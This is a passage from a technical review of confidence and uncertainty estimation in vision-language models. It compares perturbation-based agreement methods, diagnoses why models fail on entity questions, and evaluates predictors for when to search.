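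where $C_r$ is the group of answers with the same meaning as $r$. In ordinary sampling, every term is the same. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.95 on five versions of the input but only 0.5 on the other five. Expected agreement falls from 0.95 to 0.725, and the chance that all ten samples match falls from 60% to about 2%.

Changing the input improves the ranking only if correct answers are more stable than wrong ones. If the change makes both equally less stable, the model looks less confident but its errors are no easier to find. The change must also preserve the correct answer. Blurring a photograph of a street sign may make the sign unreadable, and a different answer is then weak evidence of whether the model read the original correctly.

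### Rephrasing the question

Khan and Fu proposed an early version of this approach in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, for models whose internal workings are hidden from users. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. A smaller model receives the image and that answer, but not the original question, and writes new questions that should have the same answer.
3. The first model answers the new questions. The confidence score is the share of its answers that match the original.

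Many of the new questions are not true rephrasings. For a picture of a surfer and the answer "water", the new questions included "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?" A model that had wrongly answered "water" to a different question could correctly answer "water" to these and look consistent. Even so, Khan and Fu found that more consistent answers were more often correct on all three datasets they tested.

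On OK-VQA, the vision-language model BLIP could answer 25% of the questions at 20% risk using only its own confidence. Among the questions where all five new answers matched, it could answer 44% at the same risk. These consistent answers were more reliable as a group, but they covered only about 40% of the dataset. Accepting only those answers would therefore have reduced the share of all questions BLIP could answer at that risk from 25% to roughly 18%.

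The gain was weaker on AdVQA, a dataset of questions written to make models fail. At 40% risk, requiring five matches raised coverage within the group from 51% to 53%, but at 30% risk it lowered coverage from 9% to 4%. Many wrong answers in this dataset had high confidence, so a second signal would have been most useful here.

### Noise, rephrasing and other models on Dyn-VQA

Ding and colleagues compared several changes using the same agreement score. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the image, had a text model rephrase the question, or did both. In another version, they drew four samples from the model being tested and three from each of the other two LVLMs.

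The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL on Dyn-VQA. The last three columns are calculated from the reported percentages. Marking every answer as unconfident would give a match rate of 0.812.

| Change between samples | Match rate | Share unconfident | Marked confident | Correct among these | AUROC of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.46 | 294 | 25% | 0.61 |
| Noise | 0.731 | 0.77 | 124 | 32% | 0.60 |
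| Rephrasing | 0.803 | 0.95 | 25 | 40% | 0.53 |
| Noise and rephrasing | 0.773 | 0.90 | 57 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Other models | 0.821 | 0.95 | 29 | 59% | 0.57 |

Rephrasing raises the match rate by 0.26 but leaves it slightly below the always-unsure baseline. Using other models beats the baseline by only 0.009, or five questions out of 547. Most of the improvement in match rate therefore comes from marking more answers as unconfident.

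The changes made the remaining confident answers more reliable, especially with other models, where 17 of 29 were correct. But they also excluded most of the correct answers, so overall the verdicts were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A stricter threshold on ordinary samples might have had a similar effect, but we would need the full scores to tell.

The evidence for using other models is stronger on Visual7W, where Qwen2.5-VL answered 48% of the questions correctly. The match rate rose from 0.570 to 0.632, and the share correct among confident answers rose from 53% to 63%. The AUROC of the verdict also rose, from 0.58 to 0.63, so this gain doesn't come only from marking more answers as unconfident.

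LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL2 benefited much less. Adding noise lowered their match rate in five of six settings, though usually by less than 0.02. Ding and colleagues explain that these models' wrong answers already vary under ordinary sampling, so the changes reveal less.

### Changing the image and question together

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, change both inputs at once. They blur the image by increasing amounts and have a text model rephrase the question at increasing temperatures. They then pair each blurred image with a question changed to a similar degree. The LVLM answers every pair, and the uncertainty score is the semantic entropy of the answers.

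They chose blur because it keeps the image's objects, colours and layout. They compare it to a short-sighted person taking off their glasses: if the person still sees the same object, they are probably sure of what it is. The comparison works for large objects, but a short-sighted person can know what a sign says and still be unable to read it without glasses.

Zhang and colleagues report that VL-Uncertainty clearly improved on earlier methods with ten models on four benchmarks. Seifi and colleagues later included the same four benchmarks in their tests and found almost no advantage over plain semantic entropy. Both methods had an average AUROC of 0.71 with ten samples. VL-Uncertainty was slightly better on long answers (0.73 against 0.72) and worse on sentences (0.61 against 0.64). Huy and colleagues also found no difference on A-OKVQA, where both methods averaged 0.715 over five models.

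### Contrasting a clear image with a distorted one

Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy (VASE), which Liao and colleagues introduced in 2025 for medical images, uses distortion in a different way. It compares the answers to a slightly changed image with those to a heavily distorted one. If the model gives the same answer when it can barely see the picture, that answer may come from language habits. According to *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026), the original formula is

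$$\text{VASE} = H\left(\text{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,p_{\text{weak}} - \alpha\,p_{\text{dist}}\right)\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{weak}}$ and $p_{\text{dist}}$ are the answer distributions for the slightly changed and heavily distorted images, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast, and $H$ is entropy. Softmax turns the results back into probabilities.

In the blue orange example, suppose all ten answers sampled from the slightly changed image are "orange". Plain semantic entropy is zero. If nine answers from the distorted image are also "orange" and one is "grey", VASE with $\alpha = 1$ is 0.54. Now suppose the model reads the colour correctly. All ten answers from the slightly changed image are "blue", while nine from the distorted image are "orange" and one is "blue". Plain semantic entropy is again zero, but VASE is 0.22, so VASE can distinguish the two cases.

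The contrast is much less useful for a stable misreading. If the model always answers "pouch" when the image is clear but usually answers "bag" when it is distorted, "pouch" depends on the image just as "blue" did and gets the same low score. VASE can also penalize a correct answer that the model could have guessed without the picture, such as the colour of grass. If all 20 samples are "orange", there is only one group, so the entropy is zero.

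*To Agree or To Be Right?* also criticizes the formula for applying softmax to values that are already based on probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$, these values lie between −1 and 2, so with two groups, neither group's final probability can exceed about 95%. The paper proposes contrasting the model's scores before converting them into probabilities. *UniVRSE* (2025) uses the same general idea of contrasting the original image with a distorted one.

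Results for VASE are mixed. *HEDGE* (2025) compared it with semantic entropy on medical questions. In one setting with Qwen2.5-VL, VASE had an AUROC of 0.891, against 0.876 for semantic entropy. With LLaVA-Med on VQA-RAD, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, at 0.753 against 0.725.

In Seifi and colleagues' tests, VASE with five samples had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy with five samples and 0.71 with ten. They say VASE takes six runs of the model. But *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) describes the standard version as using ten ordinary samples plus ten from altered images. If Seifi and colleagues likewise drew five ordinary samples plus five from altered images, VASE needs as many runs as semantic entropy with ten samples and ranks answers no better.

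### Changing only the image

Huy and colleagues argue that rephrasing mostly measures sensitivity to wording. They combined different phrasings with different noisy images and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common phrasing in a group accounted for 54% of its answers on average, and the most common image for 39%. For Gemma3, the figures were 37% and 35%. The comparison also depends on how much the phrasings and images were changed, and the image noise was mild.

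Their own method, Visual Semantic Entropy, keeps the question fixed. It adds mild random noise to ten copies of the image, samples one answer for each, and groups the answers by meaning. It then chooses a typical answer $p_k$ from each group and computes

$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two typical answers. The score is highest when the answers are split between large groups with very different meanings.

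The table shows the average AUROCs:

| Dataset | Models | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 5 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.775 |
| OK-VQA | 4 | 0.734 | 0.715 | 0.758 |
| MM-Vet | 2 | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.780 |

On OK-VQA, most of the average gain over semantic entropy comes from LLaVA-NeXT, and the other three models improved by only about 0.01. The gain also varies by model on VILP, where the method raised AUROC from 0.535 to 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Gemma3.

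The noise accounts for most of the improvement. When Huy and colleagues added it to plain semantic entropy on A-OKVQA, AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06 for the three models they tested. Replacing entropy with the new distance score added another 0.003 to 0.022.

It is less clear that the noise works by exposing ambiguity in the relevant part of the picture. In another test on A-OKVQA, Huy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.791 when they added noise only to objects named in the question or answer, 0.752 when they added it only to the rest of the image, and 0.783 when they added it everywhere. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 0.711 without noise. If so, noise that missed the named objects still produced more than half the gain of noise everywhere, so part of the benefit may come from uncertain answers being easier to disturb in general.

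The amount of noise also matters. Huy and colleagues got the best results at the lowest level they tested, a standard deviation of 20, and stronger noise reduced the AUROC slightly. Ding and colleagues' strongest noise was more than five times that level if pixel values ran from 0 to 1 in their study and from 0 to 255 in Huy and colleagues'. This could be one reason why Ding and colleagues saw less benefit.

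Seifi and colleagues did not test Visual Semantic Entropy, so their finding that image and text changes bring no consistent gain doesn't settle whether the method works. But Huy and colleagues were testing a method they had developed themselves, and their results include a wrong answer that kept a low uncertainty score after the noise was added.

### When models share the error

Other models can expose an error that one model repeats under every change to the input. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. They trained a small network to detect errors from the first model's hidden states, then combined its score with one based on a second model's hidden states. Combining the scores raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when they tested on a different dataset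 from the one used for training.

A second model may help simply because it is better. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination with Qwen2.5-72B gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden states. A user who can run the larger model might do better to ask it the question directly. But smaller models can help too, as a Llama model with three billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 in the same test.

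On Dyn-VQA, 12 of the 29 answers that Ding and colleagues' cross-model version marked as confident were wrong. Many of these questions have answers that change over time, so models trained on similar material may have learned the same outdated fact. Their agreement would then make the wrong answer look more reliable, and rewording the question or adding noise to the image would not give them the current fact.

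## Whether low confidence means missing knowledge

A low confidence score signals that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause, which determines what would help. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Given a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China, an LVLM placed it in Beijing because it took the building for the Forbidden City. Given a picture of a pale tussock moth, an LVLM recognized the species but answered that it was native to the east coast of North America, when it lives in Asia and Europe. Looking up the identified subject in an encyclopaedia would have corrected the answer about the moth but confirmed the wrong answer about the palace, because the entry would have been about the Forbidden City.

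An LVLM can fail to answer a question about an entity (a person, place, species or thing in the picture) in at least four ways:

- The image is too poor to show the entity clearly. A better photograph may help.
- The image is clear, but the model doesn't recognize the entity. An image search or a stronger model could identify it.
- The model recognizes the entity but doesn't know the fact. It needs to look the fact up.
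- The model knows the fact when the question names the entity, but doesn't recall it from the picture. Putting the name in the question may be enough.

A model with this recall problem might answer "Where is Tom Cruise from?" correctly but fail on "Where is this actor from?" next to his photograph. According to Vo and colleagues, two earlier studies of models' internal workings found that this happens because the model identifies the entity too late in its layers to recall facts about it. One of those studies found that models did better when prompted to name the entity before answering.

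### Sorting the errors

Vo and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-3, Llama-3.2-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They used 4,863 questions from PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 questions about plants and animals in images from iNaturalist. They sorted each model's results as follows:

1. They asked the model whether the image showed the correct entity, then asked about three wrong entities of the same type. If the model didn't answer yes to the correct one and no to all three others, they labelled the case "unknown entity".
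2. If the model passed, they asked the original question. A correct answer counted as a success.
3. If the answer was wrong, they asked again with the entity's name in the question. They labelled the case "unrecallable fact" if the new answer was correct and "unknown fact" if it was still wrong.

Both datasets contain mostly clear images, so the researchers created the poor ones. They took images in which a model had recognized the entity and degraded them with increasing blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution until the model no longer recognized it. The table leaves out these artificial cases and shows the range over the four models.

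| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Unknown fact | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Success | At most 35% | At most 21% |

Most errors came after the model had passed the recognition check. Unknown facts were usually the largest group, but a substantial share of errors disappeared when the question named the entity. If a system looked up a fact every time the model passed the check but answered incorrectly, the lookup would often be unnecessary because the model could already supply the fact.

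Vo and colleagues stress that these categories are operational, meaning they describe how a model behaved in the tests and don't establish the true cause of each error. They acknowledge that a model can pass the recognition check with too coarse an idea of the entity. The wrong names in the check came from broad groups such as insects, so a model that could see only that the picture showed some kind of moth might accept "pale tussock moth" and reject a beetle, a grasshopper and a bee. If it then answered correctly once the question named the species, its error would count as a failure of recall, although it had never identified the species. The check can also be too strict, since a model that tends to answer yes will fail it even if it could have named the entity.

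### Confidence scores against internal states

Vo and colleagues next tested whether confidence scores could predict the result of each step. They compared the scores with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal vectors that a model computes from the image and question before it starts writing its answer.

The measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected cases that belong to the group of interest, and recall is the share of that group that the selection includes. PR-AUC summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the group's share of all cases, so each decision has its own chance level. These are the averages over the four models, multiplied by 100:

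| Decision | Chance | Token probability | Similarity of samples | Semantic entropy | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognized or not | 74.5 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 86.7 |
| Image degraded or entity unknown | 31.4 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 97.0 |
| Answer right or wrong, after recognition | 29.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 29.8 | 62.7 |
| Fact unknown or not recalled | 49.8 | 47.9 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 53.5 |

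All three confidence scores stay within three points of chance on every decision. Trying more scores hardly helped. Even when Vo and colleagues picked the best of ten for each model, the average for right and wrong answers was only 31.4.

Two of the chance levels look wrong. The researchers used equal numbers of degraded images and unknown entities, so chance should be about 50 for telling those apart. Unknown facts greatly outnumbered unrecallable ones, so chance should be well below 50 for the decision about facts. The two chance levels are probably swapped in the paper, along with their confidence scores. If so, the confidence scores are still within about two points of chance, but the probe's 53.5 on facts is 22 points above it. Vo and colleagues may therefore be underrating this probe's signal when they call it weak.

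Neither token probability nor agreement separated right answers from wrong ones here, although both do so at least moderately well in most other studies. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the four models could answer without the image, which probably excluded many easy questions with confident, correct answers. They did not test the scores on the unfiltered questions, so this explanation is a conjecture.

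Training also explains some of the probes' advantage. A classifier trained on the answers' token probabilities scored 53.6 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 30.0 for the standard score and 62.7 for the best probe. The probabilities contain useful information that the standard formula misses, although the classifier may have partly learned which kinds of questions are easy. The probes also depend on their training data. The right-or-wrong probe scored 51.9 on iNaturalist when the researchers trained it only on PopVQA.

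The probe could have reached its score of 97.0 for degraded images by detecting the damage, without any information about whether the entity was still recognizable. Every degraded image contained added blur and noise, while the images of unknown entities were clean. Degraded images also made up half of the failures in the recognition test, which probably raised the probe's score there. Vo and colleagues warn that their test doesn't cover natural problems such as a partly hidden object or an unusual viewpoint.

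They also used the probes to choose a remedy for each question. Depending on the predicted failure, GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the entity, supplied facts or rewrote the question to include the name the tested model had given. The tested model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, for example from 30.1% to 64.3% for Qwen3-VL on PopVQA. In most settings, the supplied facts contributed most to the gain. The experiment had no comparison in which every question received the same help, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right remedy and how much from GPT-5's knowledge.

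### Correct answers without knowledge

A correct answer can be misleading too, because the model may have guessed it or worked it out from the question alone. For example, a model could answer "forest" to the iNaturalist question "What is the habitat of this animal?" without seeing the picture, and often be right. If it gives that answer in every sample, the agreement shows only that "forest" is its usual answer to such questions.

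To screen for this, Vo and colleagues replaced each image with a white canvas and asked the same question. They removed a question for all four models if any one of them still answered it correctly. They also removed yes-or-no questions and questions that offered a choice with "or". These filters reduced the PopVQA sample from 6,300 questions to 4,863 and the iNaturalist sample from 4,400 to 2,116.

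Testing with a blank image can't detect a guess that depends on part of the picture. In one PopVQA question, the model must name the country of a pictured building, the Gerasimov Institute of Cinematography in Russia. A model might guess Russia from a sign in Cyrillic without recognizing the institute. The recognition check gives some protection against such guesses, because Vo and colleagues count a correct answer as a success only if the model has also passed that check.

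In an earlier benchmark, *MM-SAP*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) separated what a model can perceive from what it cannot. They wrote or collected 1,150 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to decline. Of these, 400 were about basic visual features such as colour, 350 required visual knowledge such as recognizing a landmark or brand, and 400 could not be answered from the image, such as questions about a sound or a later event. Vo and colleagues' categories do not include questions that the image cannot answer, many of which would remain unanswerable even with a sharper photograph or an encyclopaedia.

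GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, declined 77% of the unanswerable questions, while no open model declined more than 38%. It also declined about 57 of the 350 knowledge questions. To test whether it knew those answers, Wang and colleagues asked again without the option to decline, and GPT-4V got 26% right. They counted these correct answers as knowledge it had failed to use, but random guessing among the four remaining options would have got 25% right, so GPT-4V may have known almost none of the answers. InfMLLM-7B, a smaller open model, got 42% right in the same test, so it probably had declined some questions it could answer, although this sample was only about 25 questions.

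Wang and colleagues also assumed that every model knew the answers to the basic visual questions, but even the best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered only 75% of them correctly. The type of question is therefore only a rough guide to what a particular model can perceive.

### Deciding when to search

Chen and colleagues' predictor decides only whether to search, without diagnosing the cause of an error. It learns from samples graded against an answer key, so the grades measure how consistently the samples are correct, not just whether they agree. Wrong answers that repeat across samples, which an agreement score would miss, can therefore be useful training examples.

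In the graded version of the method, Chen and colleagues reverse the 1-to-5 scale, so a high score means a search is needed. In one example, the question is when humans first landed on a planet shown in the picture. The answers vary, but their average grade is 4.1, which becomes a search score of 1.9. The predictor learns to estimate this score from the image and question alone. Labelling about 340,000 training questions took roughly ten million sampled answers, but each new question needs only one extra run of the predictor.

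On the mixture of question types, the graded version made 51% fewer searches, which cut the time spent before answering by 31%, from 619 to 428 seconds for the whole set. Its grades were slightly better than with constant searching, but the share of words matching the answer key was slightly lower (31.0 against 32.4). When the researchers simply asked the tested model whether it needed a search, it requested one for only 13% of the questions and gained almost nothing.

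The results for each dataset show where the saving comes from. The last column below gives the score we would expect from searching for the same share of questions, chosen at random. We calculated it from the scores for never searching and always searching.

| Test set | Never search | Always search | Share searched | Score with predictor | Same share at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life VQA | 30.0 | 40.7 | 62% | 36.8 | 36.6 |
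| Private VQA | 22.9 | 24.4 | 68% | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| Dyn-VQA, Chinese | 19.2 | 39.0 | 84% | 36.5 | 35.8 |
| Dyn-VQA, English | 21.6 | 34.9 | 76% | 32.1 | 31.7 |
| Visual7W | 54.5 | 52.0 | 3% | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Mixture | 34.4 | 38.6 | 49% | 39.9 | 36.5 |

Within each dataset, the predictor did little or no better than a random choice. Its clear advantage on the mixture comes from distinguishing between types of question. It triggered a search for most of the knowledge questions, for hardly any of the simple questions in Visual7W, and for none of the image captions, which made up another sixth of the mixture. Visual7W and the captions account for nearly two-thirds of the searches it avoided.

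The training data may explain this. About 95% of the questions came from two datasets, InfoSeek and VQA v2, with average grades of 1.8 and 4.3. A predictor could fit most of these labels by learning which dataset a question resembled. This would also explain why a predictor trained on Qwen-VL-7B's answers worked for other models. GPT-4o with this predictor scored 53.0 on the mixture while searching for half of the questions, compared with 52.9 when it always searched. Needing fewer searches is useful, but it is weak evidence that the predictor has found the knowledge boundary of any one model.

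A wrong answer also doesn't mean that a search would help. On MMMU, searching every time lowered Qwen-VL-Max's score from 51.3 to 41.4. Searching only when the predictor called for it, on 61% of the questions, still lowered the score to 44.4. Chen and colleagues trained another version on human judgements of whether a search would help. It triggered a search on only 7% of the questions and raised the score to 52.7. A predictor that decides when to search may work better if it is trained on the benefit of searching rather than on the model's past errors.

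The tests on Dyn-VQA were also easier than real use, because people wrote the search queries by combining the question with the content of the image. In effect, they had already recognized the entity for the model. Without this help, a system that mistakes Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City would search for the wrong place. It would need an image search first, and Chen and colleagues leave the choice between text and image search to future work.

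### Choosing what to do next

Token probability and agreement on the final answer can help a system decide whether to answer, using a threshold based on the error rate it can accept. They are much less useful for deciding whether to request a better photograph, run a search or decline to answer, because a blurred image and an unknown fact can both make the model's answers disagree.

Agreement could tell a system more if it also covered the steps before the answer. The system could ask the model several times to name the entity, then ask the original question with and without that name. This adapts Vo and colleagues' tests to questions without an answer key:

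| What the system finds | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The names vary and the image is blurred or dark | Image quality | Ask for a better image |
| The names vary but the image is clear | Recognition | Search by image or use a stronger model |
| The names agree, and the answers agree only when the question includes the name | Recall | Use the answer to the question with the name |
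| The names agree, but the answers vary even with the name | Missing fact | Look up the named entity |
| The answers still vary after a search | Unclear | Abstain |
| The names and answers agree throughout | None detected | Answer if such answers have been reliable enough |

Neither Vo et al. nor Chen et al. tested this procedure, and it would need thresholds for how much agreement is enough at each step. For models that provide token probabilities, the probability the model assigns to a short, direct name could replace some of the repeated samples. Image quality still needs a separate check, because adding noise to expose unstable answers doesn't show whether the original photograph or the model's recognition was at fault.

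Another check is to ask the same question with a blank image. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the picture, so its confidence is poor evidence that it recognized anything. The answer could still be correct, as "forest" often would be.

The procedure would also miss a misidentification that the model repeats consistently. If the model wrongly names the Forbidden City every time and always answers "Beijing", the names and answers agree throughout and the system gives the wrong answer. A search for the Forbidden City wouldn't reveal the mistake, but an image search might, because it doesn't depend on the name the model gave.
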